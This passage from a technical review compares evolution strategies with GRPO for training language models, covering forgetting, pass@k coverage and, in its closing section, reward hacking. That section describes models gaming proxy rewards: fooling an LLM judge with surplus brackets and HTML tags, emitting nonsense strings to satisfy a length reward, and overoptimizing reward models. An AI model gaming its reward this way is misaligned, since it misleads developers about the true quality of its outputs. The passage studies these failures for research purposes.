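| Countdown | 53.0 | 56.4 | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| GSM8K | 77.4 | 80.4 | 55.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH | 59.1 | 63.2 | 32.2 | 35.6 |
| OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 15.2 | 18.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 |

Abdi and colleagues then tracked the Qwen model's HellaSwag score while it trained on Countdown. The score was stable with GRPO, but with ES it fell by about 10 per cent from its best value and kept falling after Countdown accuracy had levelled off at around 200 updates. After 500 updates, ES had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had. They attribute the forgetting to these large changes, which affected nearly every weight.

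Hoy and colleagues found more mixed results. On single tasks, ES matched or beat GRPO, except in chemistry after only 100 updates.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 updates | ES, 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

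They also trained one model on all four tasks in turn. With 300 ES updates per task, it lost much of what it had learned earlier, so they reduced the number to 100. These are its scores, in per cent, on two tests that were not part of the training:

| After training on | MMLU, ES | MMLU, GRPO | IFEval, ES | IFEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 77.5 | 77.5 | 79.7 | 79.7 |
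| Countdown | 77.0 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Mathematics | 76.2 | 77.5 | 82.6 | 80.6 |
| Chemistry | 74.6 | 78.0 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| BoolQ | 73.8 | 78.3 | 81.9 | 78.4 |

MMLU fell by 3.7 points with ES and rose by 0.8 with GRPO. The steady fall in MMLU is more convincing than the changes in IFEval, where a point or two could be chance because the test has only about 540 prompts. In a single run with Llama 3.2 3B, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4 to 20.3 per cent during training on the three later tasks with ES, but rose from 37.8 to 40.3 per cent with GRPO.

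The KL measurements also show why ES may not follow Shenfeld and colleagues' rule. After Countdown training, the ES model had changed less than the GRPO model on Countdown prompts (a KL divergence of 0.21 against 0.38) but more on the other three tasks (an average of 0.11 against 0.05). GRPO computes every update from responses to the new task, whereas ES adds noise unrelated to that task. How much an ES model changes on the new task is therefore a poor guide to how much it changes on others.

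### A random walk through the weights

Hoy and colleagues explain the large weight changes as a random walk. With step size $\alpha$ and $N$ copies, the ES update moves a weight by $\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_n Z_n\varepsilon_n$ per round. If the weight has no effect on the reward, the standardised scores $Z_n$ and the noise $\varepsilon_n$ are unrelated. The squared scores average 1, so the movement has a variance of $\alpha^2/N$. Adding this up over $T$ rounds and $d$ weights gives

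$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta_T-\theta_0\rVert^2 = \frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}$$

The runs used a step size of 0.00075, 30 copies, 100 rounds per task and about 4 billion weights. One round moves a typical weight by $0.00075/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.000137$. A random walk of 100 steps covers 10 times that distance, or 0.00137. Multiplying by the square root of 4 billion, about 63,200, gives a total length of 86.6 for the change across all weights.

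| After task | Predicted length, ES | Measured length, ES | Measured length, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

The agreement holds even though the formula contains nothing about the tasks. The weights would have moved just as far if the scores had been random numbers. The distance they moved is therefore almost no guide to what the model learned, and a change 1,000 times larger than GRPO's is not in itself evidence of damage.

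The walk does harm only where an old task is sensitive to it. By the same reasoning as for the new task, if an old task's loss has curvature $\lambda_i$ in direction $i$, the expected damage after $T$ rounds is about

$$\frac{\alpha^2\,T}{2N}\sum_i\lambda_i$$

The effect of random noise in the ES updates grows in proportion to the number of rounds, which roughly matches how the ES model's MMLU score fell. Using more copies of the model would reduce it. Hoy and colleagues also moved the original weights in random directions and found that scores on unrelated tests fell in much the same way as along the ES update. This is good evidence that noise alone can cause forgetting. Moving the weights the same distance in GRPO's direction did more damage, but GRPO itself moved them only a tiny distance.

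### The reply that small training sets are to blame

Ba and colleagues accept that ES moves the weights much further than GRPO (41 to 44 times as far in their experiments), but argue that this need not cause forgetting. They think overfitting to small training sets better explains the earlier losses, and point out that Abdi and colleagues measured forgetting with one model, one training task and one test. Ba and colleagues trained their own models on all of GSM8K. The table shows the average change on five other tests, in percentage points.

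| Model | One response, GRPO | One response, ES | Best of 32 responses, GRPO | Best of 32 responses, ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +0.7 | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +2.3 | +1.4 | −1.6 | +2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.9 | −0.5 | −1.6 | +0.2 |

ES caused no broad loss here. Ba and colleagues also argue that only a small share of the weight changes matters. When they reset the 78 per cent of changed weights that had moved least in Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K accuracy was 81.6 per cent, compared with 81.7 for the full ES model and 77.7 for the original. Resetting 93 per cent lowered it to 78.4.

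But a random walk produces the same pattern of many small changes and few large ones. The measured sizes for Qwen2.5 7B closely follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.0008:

| Size of the change | Share of changed weights, measured | Share in the normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.00025 | 25.4% | 24.5% |
| Up to 0.0005 | 47.5% | 46.8% |
| Up to 0.001 | 78.4% | 78.9% |
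| Up to 0.0015 | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Up to 0.002 | 98.1% | 98.8% |

The resetting experiment does not show that learning took place in a small set of weights. Keeping the largest 22 per cent of these changes would preserve about two thirds of the useful part of the update even if that part were spread thinly over every weight. Ba and colleagues also found that many of the very largest changes were in normalisation weights, which rescale the signals inside the network. Rounding may contribute to this, because 16-bit numbers near 1 can change only in relatively large jumps.

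The overfitting explanation also has problems. Hoy and colleagues saw no overfitting with 200 problems, and GRPO training on the same problems did not cause similar losses. In Abdi and colleagues' experiment, HellaSwag scores kept falling while Countdown accuracy held steady. Overfitting would normally lower accuracy on new Countdown puzzles first.

Ba and colleagues did not vary the size of the training set either. Their step size was a third of Hoy and colleagues', which reduces the damage from a random walk ninefold. Two passes over GSM8K took about 230 rounds, compared with 400 for Hoy and colleagues' four tasks. Together these differences make the expected damage about 16 times smaller, which would reduce Hoy and colleagues' loss of 3.7 points on MMLU to about 0.2 points, too little to notice. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differ, but it shows that the random-walk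 account can explain both results.

### An experiment to separate the two explanations

A decisive experiment would start from the setting in which ES forgot most and change one thing at a time. It would use several random seeds and record accuracy on the training problems, on new problems of the same kind, and on tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag. The two explanations predict different results on the unrelated tests:

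| Change to the original run | If overfitting causes the forgetting | If the random walk causes it |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 training problems instead of 200, with the same step size and number of rounds | Much less forgetting | About the same |
| 120 copies instead of 30, with the same step size | Little or no improvement | About a quarter as much |
| Scores shuffled among the copies, so that the model learns nothing | No forgetting | About the same |

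The shuffled run is the most informative because it keeps the random walk but removes any chance to overfit. If its MMLU score fell as far as in the original run, the training problems could not be the cause. If it fell less, the difference would come from what the model learned, and the run with 7,000 problems would show how much of that was overfitting.

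## Whether reward training widens or narrows the range of problems solved

Reinforcement learning makes a model right more often on its first attempt, but researchers disagree about why. The model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may only produce more reliably the correct answers it already gave occasionally. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) call the first capability expansion and the second efficiency improvement. Researchers usually distinguish them using pass@k at large k, which measures the share of problems the model solves at least once in many attempts (its coverage).

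### Base models overtake their trained versions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards. For mathematics, the researchers used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They drew 128 to 1,024 responses to each problem. The trained models solved more problems when each model had few attempts, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test of quantitative reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The same pattern held for programming and visual reasoning.

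On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model did not, but missed four that the starting model solved.

Yue and colleagues also tracked Qwen2.5 7B during a GRPO run on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. Scores are in per cent.

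| Training | Omni-MATH test, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH test, 256 attempts | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss of coverage came later. By the end, the model's score at 256 attempts had fallen by 5.2 points, or about 43 of the 821 test problems. Models trained with five other algorithms scored between 67.0 and 69.7 per cent at 256 attempts, close to the base model. These results are better evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning fails to widen coverage than that it must narrow it.

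By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. This would be expected if those solutions contained methods that the base model lacked.

### Why rewarding likely answers reduces variety

A common explanation for lost coverage is entropy collapse, in which a model's choices become less and less random during training. Ba and colleagues quote a relation from a 2025 paper on entropy by Ganqu Cui and others. For a model in which each option $a$ has its own adjustable score, one policy-gradient step changes the entropy $H$ by about

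$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(\log p_a,\; p_a A_a\right)$$

where $p_a$ is the option's probability, $A_a$ is its advantage, $\eta$ is the step size, and the covariance weights each option by its probability. Entropy falls when the options with high advantages are already the likely ones.

Suppose a problem has two correct methods, A and B, and a wrong one, C. The average reward is 0.7, so the correct methods have an advantage of +0.3 and the wrong one −0.7. The table uses a step size of 1.

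| Method | Start | Change in score ($p_a A_a$) | After one step | When C has fallen to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 60% | +0.18 | 67.5% | 96.1% |
| B (correct) | 10% | +0.03 | 9.7% | 2.9% |
| C (wrong) | 30% | −0.21 | 22.8% | 1.0% |

B becomes less likely even though it is correct, because A's score rises six times as fast. The covariance is 0.057, but the entropy falls by 0.069 nats because the relation between them is exact only for very small steps. If B were the only correct method, the covariance would be −0.024 and the entropy would rise at first.

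Losing B does no harm on this problem, because A also works. But if only B works on a new problem, and the model chooses among the methods in the same proportions there, its chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts falls from 81 to 38 per cent.

Raising the sampling temperature restores some randomness. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This helped slightly at large k, but the base model still did better. A higher temperature makes every unlikely token more likely, including the bad ones, so it cannot selectively bring back a lost method.

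### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25.

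For AIME 2024, the researchers first removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning, which left 18. Among the hardest of these, they confirmed sound solutions to five problems for the base model and four for the trained one. A difference of one problem is very weak evidence that the base model can solve a wider range. The programming results are more convincing, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

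Pass@k measures only whether a model solves problems, so it can also miss learning such as the reuse of smaller skills in new combinations. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tracked the structure of the expressions that models wrote in Countdown. Reinforcement learning enabled the models to solve problems with more numbers than in training and to succeed with arrangements of operations that the training had not included.

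### How small improvements can add up to a new ability

Zhai and colleagues say capability expands only when the trained model solves a problem that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts. Taken literally, this almost never happens, because a language model gives every token a nonzero probability unless the sampling program cuts off the unlikely ones. A useful definition therefore has to limit the number of attempts.

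If a solution has ten steps and the base model gets each one right 20 per cent of the time, it completes the whole solution about once in 10 million attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90 per cent, the model completes the solution 35 per cent of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, but completing the whole solution is in practice a new ability.

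If only the final answer were rewarded, the model would almost never receive a reward, but partial credit, easier problems or a few worked examples might help it achieve its first successes.

The clearest case of reward training producing an ability that was absent in practice is in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025). Sun, Cao and colleagues invented a programming language based on an old puzzle game, so the models could not have seen solutions during pretraining. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. GRPO made no progress when it rewarded only fully correct programs. For about 100 steps, the researchers instead gave partial credit for the share of tests each program passed, then switched back to the strict reward. Fewer than 1 per cent of programs were fully correct for some 450 more steps. Accuracy then rose abruptly, and the final model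 solved the whole family.

The effect also depends on the difficulty of the training problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. On problems in this range, GRPO improved pass@1 but not pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42 points. A solution counted only if every step was correct, so lucky guesses cannot explain the gain. However, the models had only 100 million parameters, and the problems all followed templates.

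### Evidence on both sides in 2026

Search agents provide some evidence that reward training widens the range of problems solved. Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer questions that need two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 questions and the base model solved 77. The trained agent gained five questions and lost one, a split that would occur fairly often by chance. In *KARL* (2026), a trained search agent scored higher with two attempts than its base model did with 16. The gap is large, but the base model might still overtake the agent if both had many more attempts, as Yue and colleagues found in their comparisons.

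The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning directly from a pretraining checkpoint improved both pass@1 and pass@32. After supervised training on the same questions, it mainly increased how often the model produced solutions it could already find. The proposed reason is that supervised training had already shown the model correct solutions, which left less to discover.

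Other work found little or no expansion in the range of problems solved. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), training corrected the model's greedy answers to 29 GSM8K problems, all of which the base model could solve within 64 samples.

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, studied programs that transform coloured grids. After supervised training on single functions only, GRPO did not teach Qwen3-8B to combine two functions. After supervised training that included 100 combined examples, the model solved 20.4 per cent of two-function tasks within 64 attempts. GRPO raised this by 2.1 percentage points, but the advantage disappeared by 512 attempts. Partial credit did not help, so Sun and colleagues' method does not work on every task.

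*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result between these extremes. After supervised training on two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without two-part examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), direct reinforcement learning on chains of four text operations stayed below 3 per cent accuracy. Accuracy reached about 40 per cent after a supervised warm-up, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50 per cent.

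Adding a few teacher-written solutions to reinforcement learning can also extend coverage on ordinary mathematics tests. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on teacher-written solutions to 20 of these problems and then applied GRPO. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the teacher supplied solutions, this is not evidence that a model can extend its coverage from its own samples alone.

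Most of these results are consistent with the view that reward training can build on rare successes but usually fails when there are none. Ordinary training runs on familiar mathematics have few new successes to build on, so they mainly make existing ones more frequent.

### Evolution strategies with many attempts

Evolution strategies (ES) might preserve more variety because they do not directly raise the probability of responses that scored well. Two studies from August 2026 compared the coverage of ES and GRPO.

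In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) at Cognizant AI Lab trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Several of these researchers also developed the ES method of Qiu and colleagues. On GSM8K they ran their own GRPO baseline. On MATH they used public models as baselines: Oat-Zero, which Liu and colleagues trained with Dr. GRPO, and SimpleRL-Zoo, the GRPO models that Yue and colleagues had tested.

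On GSM8K, reinforcement learning was usually better than ES with one attempt, the two were about level with two, and ES led with more. On the three mathematics tests, ES led with many attempts for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. With 32 billion parameters, it led clearly only on Minerva and was about equal on the other two. The base model never overtook ES.

ES could keep its coverage simply by learning less, since GRPO's losses in Yue and colleagues' run also came late. Hayes and colleagues checked this by counting problems that training moved from never solved to solved at least once, or the reverse. These are the counts for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

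| Test | ES: gained | ES: lost | Oat-Zero: gained | Oat-Zero: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| OlympiadBench | 56 | 15 | 33 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 6 | 16 | 40 |

ES gained more problems and lost fewer, so it did more than stay near the base model. But the two models came from different training setups, so the algorithm may not account for the whole difference in the table.

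Ba and colleagues, who work at universities in China and Singapore and at Huawei, compared ES with GRPO using matched compute. In the easier setting, they ran GRPO themselves on GSM8K. In the harder one, they used a GRPO model from an earlier paper that one of them, Zhi Zheng, co-wrote. The table repeats the single-attempt averages given earlier and includes scores for 32 attempts, all in per cent.

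| Model | Base: 1, 32 attempts | GRPO: 1, 32 attempts | ES: 1, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, easier setting | 41.0, 80.2 | 42.9, 79.9 | 41.5, 80.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, easier setting | 44.1, 78.6 | 47.1, 77.0 | 45.9, 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, easier setting | 60.1, 83.0 | 61.0, 81.5 | 59.6, 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, harder setting | 47.7, 77.4 | 52.9, 78.0 | 49.9, 78.9 |

In every row, GRPO led at one attempt and ES led at 32. ES also led on average at 16 attempts. In the easier setting, GRPO fell below the base model at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and test, while ES did so in five.

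Two of the six tests in the easier setting are multiple-choice, so their scores at 32 attempts partly measure how widely a model spreads its guesses. On GPQA, which has four options, the smallest model scored below chance (25 per cent) with one attempt but above 94 per cent with 32. Without these two tests, ES still led GRPO at 32 attempts, by about 1 to 3 points.

Both studies used plain GRPO without DAPO's Clip-Higher, which is meant to preserve variety. The omission may not matter much, since DAPO scored only 67.0 per cent at 256 attempts in Yue and colleagues' comparison. Both studies also sampled all models at a temperature of 0.6, and a higher temperature might suit GRPO's narrower distribution better when many attempts are allowed.

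### The diversity argument and its conditions

Ba and colleagues' theory starts from the noisy copies that ES creates. If copy $i$ solves a problem with probability $p_i$, and $\bar p$ is the average over $N$ copies, then

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)\;\ge\;1-(1-\bar p)^N$$

The left side is the chance of success with one response from each copy, and the right side is the chance with $N$ responses from a single model of average ability. With two copies that succeed 90 and 10 per cent of the time, the left side is 91 per cent and the right side is 75 per cent. The two sides are equal only if all the copies have the same chance of solving the problem.

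A developer deploys only the updated central model, though, not the copies. For the advantage to carry over, two further conditions must hold. First, a mixture of the copies that favours those with high rewards must have a higher pass@k than the model before the update. Second, the updated model's success rates must be close to the mixture's. If $m$ is the mixture's lead in pass@k and $\varepsilon$ is the average KL divergence between the two models' chances of success, the proof requires

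$$m > k\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$$

At 32 attempts, a lead of 2 percentage points requires $\varepsilon$ to be below 0.0000008. ES can still improve pass@k when this condition fails, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. The theory explains how ES could widen coverage, and the evidence that it does comes from the experiments.

Greedy decoding may be a simpler explanation for part of the effect. Hayes and colleagues used it during ES training, as did Ba and colleagues in their easier setting. The reward then depends only on which token is most likely at each position. Raising that token's probability from 60 to 99 per cent does not change the response, so it does not increase the reward, except by making the choice more robust to noise in the weights. GRPO samples its responses, so making unlikely wrong tokens rarer does increase its reward. Running ES with the same sampling temperature as GRPO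 would show how much of the difference comes from greedy decoding.

### Running GRPO and ES in sequence

Ba and colleagues also split the same number of updates equally between ES and GRPO. In the harder setting, ES followed by GRPO scored 52.3 per cent with one attempt, close to GRPO's 52.9, and 79.2 per cent with 32 attempts, the highest of any method. But these scores are averages over four tests, two of which have only 30 problems each, so a single problem in either changes the average by 0.8 points.

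The same order did not work for Llama 3.2 3B. The model reached 46.7 per cent with one attempt but only 76.5 per cent with 32, which was below both GRPO alone and the base model. Running GRPO first gave 46.6 per cent with one attempt and 78.5 per cent with 32, keeping most of GRPO's gain at one attempt and almost all of the base model's coverage. Running the two methods in sequence offers a useful compromise, but neither order is reliably better.

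### When coverage matters

A person who asks a chatbot one question usually reads one answer, so pass@1 matters most. Pass@k matters when a program can generate many candidates and recognise a correct one, for example by running software tests or a proof checker. Hayes and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry after a search through many candidate proofs. Coverage also matters for further reinforcement learning, because a correct answer can be rewarded only if the model sometimes produces one.

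Majority voting lies in between, because it succeeds only when the correct answer is the most common one. Hayes and colleagues found that ES overtook reinforcement learning as the number of votes grew. With 32 votes, Ba and colleagues' averages for ES and GRPO differed by less than 2 points, and GRPO led for Llama. Wider coverage is therefore less useful when there is no way to check the answers.

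### A test for new ability

A convincing test would use problems like those in Sun and colleagues' invented language, with answers that are hard to guess and, where possible, steps that a program can check. Researchers would first sample the base model enough times to put an upper limit on its success rate. Sun and colleagues' 12,800 failures, for example, suggest an average rate below about 0.02 per cent. Researchers would also tune the sampling temperature separately for each model.

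One copy of the base model would then train with reinforcement learning, without any outside solutions. A second copy would train only on correct responses sampled from the base model, using the same total number of rollouts. If the second copy matched the first, better use of solutions the base model could already produce would be enough to explain the gain. If the base model produced no correct responses but reinforcement learning still succeeded, it must have built the solution from partial successes.

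Sun and colleagues tested how general the ability was by giving their models new problems. The models handled harder versions of familiar tasks and new combinations of skills, but largely failed when a problem needed a different kind of idea.

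## Reward hacking and other risks of training on rewards

The comparisons of coverage counted an answer as correct if it earned full reward. That is nearly true when a program checks a numerical answer, but most rewards are proxies for what a developer wants. Incorrect code can pass its tests, and a reward model is trained on a limited set of human comparisons. Reward hacking means scoring well on such a proxy in a way its designers did not intend. Supervised training avoids this risk because it uses no reward, but the model still learns the faults in its training data.

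### Why a higher score can mean a worse answer

Suppose a response's proxy score is its true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, and both follow normal distributions with mean 0. A response with score $s$ then has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and error vary equally, a response that scores 2 has an expected quality of only 1, because choosing high scores partly means choosing errors that happen to raise the score. But average quality still rises with the score, so errors of this kind could never make further training harmful.

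*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that further training against a reward model eventually becomes harmful. One likely reason is that reward models are unreliable on unfamiliar text. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, which is often true of ordinary answers but not of one padded to ten pages. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that training compresses goals such as truthfulness, helpfulness and safety into a single score, so a model can raise the score without advancing those goals.

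Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against a small reward model and measured its true quality with the large one. They used either PPO without a KL penalty or best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true reward followed

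$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the curve gives:

| KL divergence from the starting model | 4 | 20 | 64 | 148 |
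|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.45 | 1.79 | 1.35 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at a KL divergence of 20 and falls back to its starting value by 148. The formula returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, whatever the constants. The small reward model's score keeps rising well past the peak, so a developer who watched only that score would miss the decline in true reward.

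In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A KL penalty worked like early stopping. It kept the model closer to its starting point but did not improve the true reward at a given KL divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Methods without a separate reward model show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting the objective for response length did not remove the overoptimization.

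How far training can usefully go depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified setting that the gain in true reward is at most

$$s\,\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.001$, the logarithm is 6.4 and the largest possible gain is $3.6s$. Ten times as many comparisons raise this limit only to $4.2s$. Allowing a KL divergence much above 6.4 would not raise the limit, but it would allow more exploitation of the reward model's errors.

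The proof assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the quality of the others, but real reward models generalise between similar responses. The predicted form still fitted well in experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, with $R^2$ values from 97 to 99 per cent.

### Language models as judges

Developers often use a language model as a judge when no program can check an answer. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with rewards from either a program or a judge. The judge was Qwen2.5 1.5B, which received the correct answer along with each response. The table gives true accuracy on the test problems, in per cent.

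| Training | 0.5B model, program | 1.5B model, program | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, training against the judge reduced the larger model's accuracy from 37.5 to 1.9 per cent. In the smaller model's runs, the judge's scores rose sharply, but true accuracy peaked early. The model had learned to add surplus brackets and new HTML tags, which misled the judge even though it had been given the correct answer.

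The gradient penalty discourages weights at which a small change would sharply alter the reward. It gave the best accuracy in every column. This result is relevant to evolution strategies (ES) because their supporters also argue that avoiding sharp peaks prevents reward hacking.

### Training a model only to be brief

Qiu and colleagues present resistance to reward hacking as one of the main advantages of ES. Their evidence is an experiment that trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers. If $y$ is the response and $s$ is the shortest correct answer, the reward was

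$$R = -\,\lvert \mathrm{length}(y) - \mathrm{length}(s)\rvert$$

with length measured in characters. The reward ignores whether the answer is right. When the question is the capital of France, any five characters earn as much as "Paris".

Training used only two questions. One asked for 3 + 5, and the other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. The reference answer to the second is "No" even though the premises imply "Yes", but only the answer's length affected training. GRPO and ES both used 30 responses per question in each of 1,000 rounds, and Qiu and colleagues ran each setting with four random seeds. They ran ES without a KL penalty, and tested GRPO both without one and with ten penalty strengths from 0.01 to 1.

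The researchers then sampled 20 responses to each of eight new questions. They rescaled the reward so that 1 means exactly the right length and 0 means 2,000 characters off. The table shows the settings that scored above 0.85, with standard deviations across runs.

| Method | Reward | KL divergence from the original | Hacking in some runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
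| GRPO, penalty 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES, noise 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES, noise 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

In the first two settings, some GRPO runs produced short strings of nonsensical symbols. Qiu and colleagues left these hacked runs out of the averages, so those two rows cover fewer than four runs each. This may be why GRPO without a penalty appears to have stayed closer to the original model than GRPO with one.

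The comparison with GRPO at a penalty of 0.0464 avoids that problem. ES with noise of 0.001 reached about the same reward with a fifth of the KL divergence, and its results varied much less between runs. This is evidence that ES found a different solution.

It is weaker evidence that ES resists hacking. On the original scale, a reward of 0.889 means responses were on average 222 characters away from the right length. A model that answered only "Paris" would have scored 1, so ES was still far from the maximum reward, and stronger optimisation might have produced hacks. There were also only eight runs. If each ES run had a 30 per cent chance of hacking, all eight would still avoid it about 6 per cent of the time.

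It is unclear whether the ES responses were entirely free of hacks. *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, a forum post about the September 2025 version of the paper, mentions "a couple of examples" of hacks under ES, but the revised version of the paper reports none.

A low KL divergence also does not show that a model is safe, because a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same gain, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* found that ES can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated prompts more than GRPO does, and the eight test questions would not reveal this.

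### Narrow and broad exploits

Qiu and colleagues attribute the result partly to ES averaging rewards over nearby weights. This favours broad regions of high reward over narrow peaks, so ES should be less likely to settle on an exploit that works only at one precise setting of the weights.

A simple calculation shows how much protection this gives. Suppose an exploit adds a bonus $h$ to the reward. As the weights move away from it, the bonus falls along a bell curve of width $w$ in each of $k$ directions and does not change in the others. With noise of size $\sigma$, the average bonus around the exploit is

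$$h\left(\frac{w^2}{w^2+\sigma^2}\right)^{k/2}$$

For $k = 10$, an exploit as wide as the noise ($w = \sigma$) keeps 3 per cent of its bonus, so it has little effect on where ES moves. An exploit ten times as wide keeps 95 per cent. ES therefore protects against narrow exploits but not against ones that many nearby models share.

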